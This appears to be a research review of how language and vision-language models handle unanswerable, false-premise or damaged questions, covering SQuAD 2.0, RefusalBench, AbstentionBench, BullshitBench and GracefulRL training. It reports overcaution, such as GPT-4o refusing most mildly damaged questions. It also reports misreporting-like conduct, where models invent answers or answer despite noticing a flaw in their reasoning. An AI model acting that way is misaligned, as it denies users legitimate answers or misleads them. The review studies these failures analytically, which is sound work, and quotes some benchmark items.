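| Mutually exclusive description | 15% | what BSkyB gave away unconditionally, when it waived a charge for some subscribers only |
| Negation added or removed | 9% | which pharmacy functions have never been outsourced, when the paragraph names one that has |
| Impossible condition | 4% | the battle after which Union forces left Jacksonville for good, when they came back |
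| None: the question is answerable | 7% | – |

The last row is noise, and a system that answers these questions correctly loses points for it.

The usual measure is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference answer is "King Charles III" and the system returns "Charles III", the answer has two of the three words and no wrong ones, so its F1 is 0.8. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0. About half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains scores 48.9 out of 100.

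The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5. When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible ones that crowdworkers had identified.

Scores then rose quickly. Davis lists two systems at about 75 and a later BERT-based system at 83. Sen and Saffari (2020) report in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* that models had passed the human score by 2020.

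### The no-answer threshold

*Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a survey, divides the task into detecting whether a question is answerable and finding the answer. Usually one network does both. It gives a score to every possible span and another score to "no answer". If *s** is the score of the best span and *s*₀ is the score of "no answer", the system abstains when

*s*₀ − *s** > τ,

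where τ is a threshold that the builder chooses. Suppose the best span scores 5.0 and "no answer" scores 4.2, so the difference is −0.8. The system answers if τ is 0 and abstains if τ is −1.

If a single softmax turns all the scores into probabilities, the difference equals ln(*p*₀/*p**), where *p*₀ is the probability of "no answer" and *p** is that of the best span. The systems in the original experiments instead abstained when the probability of "no answer" was above a threshold. The two rules can disagree because similar spans split the probability between them. Suppose "no answer" has a probability of 40%, and "Bald Eagle Protection Act", "the Bald Eagle Protection Act" and "Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940" have 20% each. With τ = 0, a system using the first rule abstains, since 40% is more than 20%. A system that abstains only when "no answer" is above 50% would answer, since the three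 spans have 60% in total.

Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a separate set of questions. This worked slightly better than taking the most probable option, perhaps because only a third of the training questions are unanswerable, compared with half of the test questions.

### Cues left by the question writers

These scores may partly reflect the superficial cues that Davis warned about. Sen and Saffari looked for such cues by training BERT separately on SQuAD 2.0 and four other datasets. In one experiment they negated every test question, so that "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and measured how often each model still gave the original answer. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 almost never did, and its F1 against the original answers fell from 75.6 to 2.0. The other four models kept 48% to 94% of their scores.

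In SQuAD 2.0, 85% of the training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable, so a model can appear to understand negation by learning to abstain whenever it encounters these words. In the other four datasets, neither figure is above 48%.

Sen and Saffari also deleted the questions, and the SQuAD model still scored 49.5, about two thirds of its normal score. They take this to suggest that some examples require no understanding of the question. The score is weak evidence of this for SQuAD 2.0, because a system that always abstained would have scored 50.1 on the same test.

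*Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) provides a better measure of how much a question's wording reveals about whether it is answerable. A classifier trained to predict this from the question alone was right 63% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, where guessing gives 50%. A full system that also read the paragraph was right 94% of the time. The wording therefore does contain cues, but most of the success depends on comparing the question with the paragraph. That comparison may still be shallow. A system could reject the question about the fourth assessment report just because the paragraph contains "third" and not "fourth".

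### Simple questions that the models had not practised

Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, wrote much simpler questions about single sentences. Given "John was born in New York", one unanswerable question is "Where did John marry?", where "New York" could be mistaken for the answer. Another is "When was John born?", which should be easy to recognize as unanswerable because the sentence contains no date or time.

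BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 78 on that dataset's unanswerable questions. On a new set of unanswerable questions, it scored 21 when there was a plausible wrong answer and only 28 when there was none. The unanswerable questions it was trained on all had a plausible wrong answer, so it may have learned to detect the small changes that crowdworkers make rather than to check whether the text contains what the question is about.

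Sulem and colleagues also trained the model on MNLI, the inference dataset from the word-salad study, before training it on SQuAD 2.0. The score rose to 76 without a tempting answer and to 46 with one. When they reduced MNLI's labels from "entailment", "contradiction" and "neither" to "contradiction" and "no contradiction", the scores were only 47 and 26. The "neither" label seems to matter because it is the MNLI label closest to "the text doesn't say".

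A model can also wrongly abstain from a question that the text answers. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested for this by adding a misleading sentence to the paragraph. For example, one question asks for the water body to the east, which is the Colorado River, and the added sentence names a water body to the west. They compared RoBERTa models trained on SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0. With the added sentence, the SQuAD 1.1 model changed from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of the questions. The SQuAD 2.0 model did so on only 8.0%, but it abstained on another 20.5% that it had previously answered correctly.

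Tran and colleagues then forced the second model to answer every question, which is equivalent to setting τ infinitely high. Its F1 on the altered paragraphs was 75.1, compared with 70.5 for the model trained without unanswerable questions. So the training had made the model better at resisting the distraction, but the improvement did not show when the model could abstain.

### Questions people really asked

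The people who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions had the paragraph in front of them and knew that it contained no answer. People looking for information ask questions without knowing whether a given text answers them. Asai and Choi studied two datasets of such questions. Natural Questions consists of Google searches, each paired with a Wikipedia page, and TyDi QA consists of questions written by native speakers of 11 languages. The table shows how accurately different methods decide whether a question is answerable.

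| Dataset | Always the more common label | Question only | Question and text | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% | – |
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% | 94.0% |

The last column shows how often one annotator agrees with the majority, which includes the annotator's own vote. Reading the text adds 31 points to the question-only accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 but only about 10 on the other two datasets. Part of this difference may come from the systems, because each row uses a different one to read the question and text together.

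The reasons questions are unanswerable also differ. Davis traced the truly unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 to false premises, but Asai and Choi found false premises in only 3% of 450 unanswerable examples from Natural Questions. One was a question about the 2008 Harry Potter film, though none came out that year. In 51%, the question was reasonable but no single paragraph on the page answered it. Another 38% were too vague or badly formed to have a definite answer, and in the remaining 8% the annotators had missed an answer on the page. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) found that 20 of 100 unanswerable examples from Natural Questions were not questions at all, including a search for a Mariah Carey tour.

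Vague questions were easy to detect from their wording, and the system wrongly treated only 7% of them as answerable, compared with 24% of questions that asked for a simple fact missing from the page. For example, when a user searched for the singer of "Angel of My Life" and the page was about a different song, Billy Joel's "My Life", the system answered "Billy Joel" with high confidence.

Much of the remaining error on Natural Questions came from deciding when to abstain. One of its tasks is to choose the paragraph that contains the answer. When Asai and Choi specified which questions had such a paragraph, their system's F1 rose from 75.8 to 84.6, close to the 87.2 that 25 people reach by pooling their answers.

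### Is the retrieved text enough?

Many current systems search a collection of documents and give the passages they find to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search can easily return a passage that, like the Billy Joel page, has the right words but not the answer. If the system then gets the question wrong, it isn't obvious whether the search or the model caused the error.

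*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a test that applies to the question and the passages together. The context *C* is sufficient for the question *Q* if there is an answer *A*′ that is plausible given the information in *C*. The passage "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question "Which country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

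The definition doesn't mention the right answer, so a passage that gives a false birthplace is still sufficient for a question about the birthplace. This also means a system can apply the test while in use, without being given the answer. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply it, and the model's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. With so few examples, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%. Checking whether the passages contain the known right answer matched the human labels 81% of the time.

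They then used this rater on three collections of questions. All the questions in one collection, Musique, officially have answers in the supplied passages, but the rater found the passages insufficient for 55% of them. Some of these ratings may be wrong, because none of the 115 examples came from Musique, whose questions require combining up to four facts.

The models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, abstained less often when given passages to read. The abstention rate fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fewer abstentions are desirable if the passages supply the answers, but when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

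Leading models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context, depending on the model and the collection. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from training. Others were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions, or came from filling in one missing step of an argument. As with Alaska's capital, whether such questions are valid inputs depends on whether the system may use what it learned in training.

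A detector that rejected every question with insufficient context would discard these correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined a smaller model's rating of whether the context was sufficient with the answering model's estimate of whether its answer was right, and used a threshold on the combined score to decide which questions to answer. On one collection, with a strict threshold, the answers Gemma 2 27B still gave were over 10% more accurate than when the threshold used only its own estimate. On Musique, where Gemma was right only 18% of the time, the best combination gave the sufficiency rating no weight.

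### Damaging a passage on purpose

Sufficient context is a yes-or-no property, but passages can be inadequate in several ways. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) starts with questions that leading models answer correctly and then damages the question or the passages. It uses 176 methods, which cover six kinds of damage at three strengths. A competent model should still be able to answer at the lowest strength, but at the other two it should refuse and state which kind of damage it found.

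Their example of ambiguity starts from a question about when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version refers only to "the company", and the passage has an extra sentence about the Dutch East India Company. The recorded answer to the original question is 1611, but in the passage the company only gains a foothold in India that year, so a careful reader might have declined to answer the original question too.

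Four language models, which were also among those tested, produced the damaged examples, and an example entered the test only if all four approved it. A human expert then checked a sample from each benchmark, accepting 93% from the first, which uses single passages from Natural Questions, and 88% from the second, which uses several documents per question. This procedure favours precision over realism, since the defects in real search results are messier.

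Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 versions of models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Their main measure, refusal accuracy, counts a refusal only if the model gives the right reason. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with single passages, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with several documents, at 47.4%.

### Noticing a problem and naming it

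A model can have low refusal accuracy because it answers when it should refuse, which gives the user a false or unsupported answer, or because it refuses for the wrong reason, which gives the user an unhelpful explanation. The next table separates these errors, using averages across the models. "Answered" is the share of damaged questions that the models answered, and "named" is the share that they refused for the right reason.

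| Damage | Example | Single passage: answered | Single passage: named | Several documents: answered | Several documents: named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | two companies fit "the company" | 50.1% | 31.4% | 32.4% | 37.9% |
| Contradiction | revenue is both $10M and $12M | 12.3% | 82.7% | 44.2% | 42.2% |
| Missing information | the CEO's name is absent | 11.5% | 88.1% | 56.9% | 28.7% |
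| False premise | a company's non-existent "Mars division" | 4.3% | 53.2% | 11.9% | 53.3% |
| Wrong level of detail | a city's average income, from two salaries | 5.7% | 7.6% | 52.8% | 2.7% |
| Not a factual question | which painting is more beautiful, from their sizes | 9.5% | 49.5% | 33.3% | 26.1% |

With a single passage, the models almost always noticed a problem when the level of detail was wrong, but they named it correctly only 7.6% of the time. In 82% of cases they reported missing information instead. It is hard to call this a serious mistake, because a passage that gives two people's salaries is also missing the city's average income. The models' main weakness was ambiguity, since they answered half of the ambiguous questions.

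The models missed problems more often when they were given several documents. They answered 57% of the questions whose crucial information was missing, compared with 12% when they were given a single passage. This is the more worrying result for retrieval systems, which usually supply several documents. Identifying the type of problem correctly still has some practical value, because a system can search again if information is missing or ask the user what they meant if the question is ambiguous.

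A model can also avoid answering damaged questions by refusing nearly everything. With single passages, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those with mild, harmless damage. Models that wrongly answered less often tended to wrongly refuse more often (correlation −0.78). The models may therefore differ more in how readily they refuse, as if each had its own value of τ, than in how well they tell good passages from bad.

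Asking the models to rate their confidence would not have provided a good threshold. They gave the highest possible rating to more than 73% of their responses, although only 40% to 69% were right.

Larger models were not reliably better at refusing. In the Qwen 1.5 family, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 13% to 56% between 4 and 7 billion parameters, but refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) to reason before responding raised its refusal accuracy by less than a percentage point. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that targeted training is the most promising remedy, but their direct evidence supports this only weakly. Extra training on human preferences between responses raised the refusal accuracy of OLMo-2 models by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 10.2 points for answering. Preference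 training of this general kind is also less targeted than the training examples in SQuAD 2.0, since it is not aimed specifically at damaged passages. AbstentionBench, which includes questions asked without a text, likewise found that leading models often fail to abstain.

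## Do language models notice when a question is broken?

The models in the last section could compare each question with a passage. Chatbot users often supply only the question, so the model has to rely on its training to determine whether an answer exists. It also has to act as its own detector, because it can reject the question only by declining to answer or explaining what is wrong.

Many broken questions have a false premise, and researchers have collected examples in datasets such as FalseQA, CREPE and (QA)². *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a question from another collection about when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. OLMo 7B, a small open model, replied that Orwell began the book in 1938 and finished it in 1939. A good response would have said that Mark Twain wrote it.

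### Twenty datasets, six reasons to abstain

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including FalseQA and (QA)². Kirichenko and colleagues selected 17 of the datasets from 82 they reviewed and made the other three. The datasets also include answerable questions to test whether a model declines to answer too often.

The questions fall into six scenarios. The last column of the table gives the abstention recall of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

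| Scenario | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | which country will host the 2050 Olympics | 79% |
| False premise | when Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer* | 53% |
| Stale | the current audience score of a television series | 95% |
| Subjective | who is the most innovative living inventor | 73% |
| Underspecified context | which of two students wants to study science, when the text says only that both saw a counselor | 69% |
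| Underspecified intent | when "we" last missed a basketball tournament | 82% |

Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it admits ignorance, adds a caveat, asks for clarification or corrects the premise. This broad definition suits the Orwell question, but a question about the most innovative inventor isn't broken in the same way. A balanced overview of several inventors would answer it well, yet the benchmark counts such an overview as an abstention.

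Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response is an abstention. To check the judge, Kirichenko and colleagues labeled 300 responses by hand, used half of them to refine its instructions and tested it on the other half, where it agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. All 300 responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so this check is weak evidence of how well the judge classifies responses from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

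The judge's instructions also include a label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge that relied on this label in doubtful cases would count too many abstentions on unanswerable questions and too few on answerable ones, and both errors would inflate the models' scores.

### A question without its problem

The three new datasets come from existing tests of mathematics and science. One, GSM8K-Abstain, uses GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Kirichenko and colleagues selected problems that give information before the final question. They kept each original and added a copy containing only the question.

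In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, and the question is "How many bolts in total does it take?" The answer is 3. The altered version in GSM8K-Abstain contains only the question. Given this version, the reasoning model s1.1 answered 1,000,000. Its reasoning included a guess that the question referred to an earlier conversation about the Golden Gate Bridge, and also mentioned the Channel Tunnel and the Three Gorges Dam.

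This kind of damage is fairly easy to detect, and even Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the altered GSM8K questions. It abstained on only 53% of the graduate-level science questions with context removed in the same way. Those questions are multiple choice, which may make a model more likely to pick an option.

### Larger models and reasoning models

The next table shows averages over all the datasets. Accuracy refers to the answerable questions.

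| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, made from Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |

Model size made almost no difference, since a Llama model with fifty times as many parameters abstained only slightly more often. Reasoning training had a large effect, lowering the two models' recall by 20 and 28 percentage points while raising their accuracy by 3 and 5 points. Kirichenko and colleagues report the average drop in recall, 24 points, as "24%". That drop is about a third of the abstentions that the original models made.

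Some of this drop may come from the test procedure, which cut the model off after about 4,000 tokens of reasoning and made it write a final answer. For s1.1, the procedure also supplied the words "Final Answer". In the bolts example, the reasoning breaks off mid-sentence while discussing the dam. But the cutoff can't explain the whole drop, because DeepSeek R1 Distill often finished reasoning on GSM8K-Abstain within 512 tokens and still abstained less than Llama 3.3.

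Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that models learn to give definite answers because reinforcement learning rewards only correct ones. Their evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. They also tested the versions of Tülu 3 released after each stage of training, and the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers lowered average recall by only one point for the 70B model and two for the 8B model. Other parts of training mattered more, since the finished 8B Tülu model had a recall of 51%, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, trained from the same base model, had 66%.

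Giving s1.1 more tokens for reasoning generally improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear pattern. On the science questions, its recall was 63%, 78% and 60% at low, medium and high effort.

Precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, was close to 1 on most datasets, so the models seldom declined answerable questions, assuming the judge was accurate. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without significantly reducing precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this teaches models to reason about uncertainty, but the improvement suggests that some failures came from lacking instructions on how to respond to a trick question.

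All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores say little about how often current models abstain.

### Finding the flaw and carrying on

The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it also read the reasoning than when it read only the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) investigated this gap in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It used competition problems that had been made unsolvable, for example by deleting key information. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information.

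They still failed often. Sometimes a model made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge in a problem about the price of an appliance. Sometimes it kept reasoning without making progress until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. One problem was to evaluate an expression containing an undefined operation, ⊗. One model's output noted that the problem might lack information, then considered whether ⊗ was associative, and never finished.

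Liu and colleagues give three pieces of evidence that the models had registered the flaw:

1. They interrupted the reasoning at words like "wait" or at paragraph breaks and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had gone round in circles, it would abstain when interrupted. When asked why the problem was unsolvable, the models often gave the right reason.
2. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether the problem was solvable. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and for most models it exceeded 80% by the end, where guessing would give 50%.
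3. They measured how confident a model was in the words "I don't know" when interrupted. This confidence was lower in the failed cases than in those where the model went on to abstain.

The first result is weaker than it looks. Long reasoning can be interrupted at many points, and a model that goes back and forth will abstain at some of them. Asking a model why a problem is unsolvable also tells it that the problem is unsolvable. The probe avoids both difficulties, but it reads activations from text the model has already written. If the model has just written that a value is missing, the probe may only be detecting that sentence. This and the low confidence suggest that the models suspect a flaw without settling on it, which is a weaker claim than the "knowingly" in the title.

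The proposed remedy uses the probe after each segment of the model's reasoning to estimate the probability that the problem is unsolvable. If this exceeds a threshold, the system inserts a warning that information may be missing, forbids assumptions, and lets the model stop early. The table shows the results on 284 unsolvable and 284 solvable problems.

| Model | Abstains on unsolvable: before | After | Right on solvable: before | After |
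|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Accuracy on solvable problems falls by at most 2.5 points. These columns don't show how many solvable problems the models newly declined, because declining a problem they would have got wrong leaves accuracy unchanged.

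The warning contributed more than stopping early did. Without the warning, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only 26% of the unsolvable problems and invented answers more often than before. The probe was also a better trigger for intervention than the model's answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained 74% of the time when the probe triggered the intervention, but 42% when the system interrupted the model and intervened only if it said "I don't know". This is the study's best evidence that the activations contain information missing from the model's answers.

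### Rejecting nonsense

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2 tests newer models on 100 nonsense questions. The project's page, *bullshit benchmark*, lists 40 questions about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use real terminology in a plausible structure. In an example from AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, the user asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colors of its dashboards.

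Three language models grade each response as a clear rejection, a partial one that raises doubts but still works with the premise, or acceptance of the nonsense. Arena, a site that compares AI models, published the share of clear rejections:

| Model | Developer | Clear rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | xAI | 67% |
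| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 2% |

According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, every developer's models accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's began to outperform the others. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43%, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74% or 79% (Arena gives both figures).

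Larger models did better on the whole, but size explains little of the gap between developers. Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, scored six times as high as DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, and several model families did worse with it, as in AbstentionBench. Arena concludes that rejecting nonsense depends on specific training choices. That is plausible, though the scores don't show what Anthropic did differently.

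The three judges agree about 80% of the time. One of them is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is also the top scorer, but favoritism toward its own responses could not explain most of its lead. If its 91% score is a simple average of the three judges' approval rates, then even if Claude had approved all of its own responses, the other two judges would have approved 86.5% of them on average.

A more serious weakness is that BullshitBench, as Arena describes it, contains only nonsense questions. A model that rejected every question would score 100%, and GPT-4o came close to rejecting every question in RefusalBench. BullshitBench therefore can't show whether Claude, which scored high, also rejects more odd but sensible questions.

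### Noticing and saying so

The scores also depend on how a model responds once it has found a problem. Suppose one model replies that invoice fonts don't affect earnings and stops there. Another says it doubts that they do, but offers a regression in case the user wants to check. Both have noticed the flaw, but only the first reply is scored as a clear rejection. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, therefore argues that the benchmark mixes the ability to detect nonsense with response style.

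One of the critique's statistics is less persuasive. It reports that models' scores correlate at more than 0.95 with how often they agree with any of the top scorers, and takes this as a sign that the benchmark rewards one dominant behavior. But agreement with a model that rejects nearly everything is almost the same thing as a high score. Consider only whether a response is a clear rejection, and suppose a model rejects a share *g* of the questions, independently of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rejects 91%. The two agree on a share of

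0.91*g* + 0.09(1 − *g*) = 0.09 + 0.82*g*

of the questions. This rises in a straight line with *g*, so the correlation would be perfect even if the models had no style in common.

The general objection still stands, and the work of Liu and colleagues supports it, since their models often mentioned a question's flaw in their reasoning and then answered anyway. A test of noticing alone could mix nonsense questions with sensible ones and ask the model which ones make sense. For a user who takes the answer at face value, though, a flaw that the model noticed but left out of its answer is as harmful as one it missed. BullshitBench measures what the user sees, which is reasonable, but a low score doesn't prove that the model can't recognize nonsense.

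### Rewarding a model for declining

If rewarding correct answers in training encourages guessing, one remedy is to reward declining too. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for a right answer, *c* for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, with *c* between 0 and 1. If a model's estimated chance of being right is *q*, its expected reward is *q* for answering and *c* for declining, so it should answer if *q* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 0, as in ordinary training, it never gains by declining.

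Ordinary training often fails to produce this simple rule. Policy-gradient methods sample several responses to each problem and make the ones with higher rewards more likely. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and an untrained model solves 20% of the problems it tries. Declining immediately earns twice the average reward of trying, so the model learns to decline, including on problems it can solve or could learn to solve. Once it declines 98% of the time, 32 responses to a problem include fewer than one real attempt on average, so the model has almost nothing to learn from.

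The same problem appears in the mathematics. Let *p*_S, *p*_F and *p*_E be the probabilities of success, declining (the "fallback") and error. The usual objective is the expected reward, *p*_S + *c p*_F. Its gradient contains each probability as a factor, so the push towards success shrinks along with the probability of success. Arora and colleagues replace this objective with

(1 − *c*) log *p*_S + *c* log(1 − *p*_E)

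and call the method GracefulRL. The first term rewards success and the second rewards avoiding errors. A logarithm becomes steeper as its argument approaches zero, which cancels the shrinking factor. The table shows the push on the logit for success in a model with just three outcomes and *c* = 0.4.

| Success / decline / error | Push from expected reward | Push from the new objective |
|---|---|---|
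| 10% / 80% / 10% | 0.058 | 0.54 |
| 1% / 98% / 1% | 0.006 | 0.59 |

The new objective also changes the best behavior. Suppose a model can't raise its success probability on a problem above *q*. Under both objectives, it should always try if *q* is at least *c*. If *q* is lower, never trying maximizes the expected reward, but the new objective is highest when the model tries a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*) of the time. With *c* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1, that is 22%. The model makes some errors this way, but it keeps practicing problems it may later solve.

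The proof that the push doesn't vanish applies to exact gradients, but real training estimates them from samples. If no sampled attempt succeeds, the first term provides no signal. In a maze task where the agent could head for the goal or retreat to a safe square, GracefulRL itself ended up always retreating at *c* = 0.8 with 16 or 32 attempts per update. With 64 attempts, it still sometimes reached the goal.

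### Results on competition problems and AbstentionBench

Arora and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. With an ordinary policy gradient and *c* = 0.4, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up declining every training problem, whereas with GracefulRL it solved 21% and declined 58%. They trained each GracefulRL model on five values of *c* at once and gave each value its own instruction in the prompt. The instruction for *c* = 0 was to always attempt an answer, and the one for *c* = 0.8 included "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

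They then tested the 4-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The cautious instruction reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, but it also lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. The model had solved at most 21% of the problems before, so it lost at least 15% of its right answers. Assuming the model answered every problem under the optimistic instruction, it answered about 27% of them under the cautious one and got two thirds of those right. Most users would prefer that to a model that answers every problem and gets four out of five wrong.

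The same model also abstained more on AbstentionBench, although it had trained only on mathematics. Its abstention F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a general assistant of the same size, scored 0.590. Arora and colleagues take this as a hint that the behavior generalizes beyond mathematics.

It is only a hint, partly because a model can get a fairly high F1 while declining far too many answerable questions. Of the 8,220 questions in the sample, 44.7% were unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would have a precision of 0.447, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.62. This comparison is rough because the published scores are averages over datasets. The scoring also differed between the models. Only the exact reply "I don't know" counted as an abstention for the GracefulRL model, while a language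 model judged the general assistant's responses. The GracefulRL prompts also included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if not confident, and the system-prompt experiment in AbstentionBench showed that instructions can raise abstention without training.

### Too hard or broken?

A model trained this way declines when it predicts that its answer would be wrong, whatever the reason. It learned this mainly from valid problems that were too hard for it, so its behavior is a form of failure prediction, the prediction of wrong answers to valid inputs. AbstentionBench labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable, so it counts declining a hard but valid problem as a mistake. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats hard problems and unanswerable ones alike.

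To a model, a broken problem and its own mistake on a valid one can look similar. In one example, an urn holds at least seven red and seven blue marbles, and someone draws seven. Drawing exactly four reds is as likely as drawing exactly five, and the task is to find which totals make this possible. The model derived an equation with no whole-number solutions, suspected it had made a mistake and declined to answer. Its suspicion was correct, because the problem is valid (14 red and 8 blue marbles work, for instance), but a broken problem could have led to the same contradiction.

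In other cases the model answers without difficulty, as did the one that invented a $9.99 handling charge. Training that model to decline when it has difficulty might not have helped.

A stronger model, or more time, may solve the marble problem, but neither can determine how many bolts "it" takes, because the sentence about the robe is missing and only the user can supply it. If the model answers only "I don't know", the user can't tell whether the problem was too hard or the question was incomplete.

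Liu and colleagues checked whether the models abstained and whether their reasons for abstaining were correct. With their remedy, R1-Distill-Llama-8B declined 61% of the unsolvable problems and correctly explained what was wrong with 53%. Without it, the figures were 17% and 14%.

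## What do models do when the image is missing, wrong or unreadable?

A question about an image can be invalid because of the image, the question or a mismatch between the two. Blind people who photograph something and ask about it run into all three problems because they can't check what the camera captured. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* presents 31,173 such photographs, each with a question the user spoke into a phone app.

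Ten crowd workers answered each question. They were told to write "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor, such as all black or too blurry, and "unanswerable" if the picture didn't contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the answers were one of these two. For example, the photograph for "What type of soup is this?" was unsuitable, and "Who is this mail for?" was unanswerable from its photograph. Some recorded questions also started late or stopped early, though one can still infer what the user meant by "oven set to thanks?"

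Three systems trained on VQAv2, a collection of questions that crowd workers wrote about ordinary photographs, scored 6% to 7% on the unanswerable VizWiz questions. Versions trained on VizWiz scored 77% to 81%. A system can get part of this gain just by declining often, and these scores don't measure how many answerable questions it declined. The VizWiz-trained versions scored 26% to 29% on answerable questions that needed more than a yes, a no or a number.

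The VizWiz team also tested the only detector of irrelevant questions publicly available in 2018. It had been trained on clean photographs artificially paired with mismatched questions. Its average precision, which summarizes how many of its rejections are correct across all thresholds, was 30.6. A detector that ranks questions at random would get about 28, the percentage of questions that are unanswerable. A detector trained on VizWiz reached 71.7, and one that used only the photographs reached 64. Bad photographs make many VizWiz questions unanswerable, and the older detector's training data didn't include any.

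### Mismatches made on purpose

Few researchers can collect unanswerable questions from thousands of blind users of an app, so most construct them. Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016), in *Question Relevance in VQA*, paired images and questions at random. Mahendru and colleagues (2017) replaced a question's image with the most similar one that lacked an object or attribute the question assumes. Zhang, Ho and Vasconcelos (2023), in *Toward Unsupervised Realistic Visual Question Answering*, object that neither method guarantees a subtle mismatch. In both datasets, CLIP's similarity score for the question and image separates many of the valid pairs from the invalid ones.

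The RGQA test contains 29,046 unanswerable questions of four kinds and 26,591 answerable ones. Eight annotators checked every unanswerable question and discarded doubtful cases.

| Subset | How the question became unanswerable | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Easy | it belongs to another image, and CLIP finds little similarity | 5,689 |
| CLIP-Hard | it belongs to another image, but CLIP finds high similarity | 11,264 |
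| PT-Easy | a random object replaces the one in the question | 6,130 |
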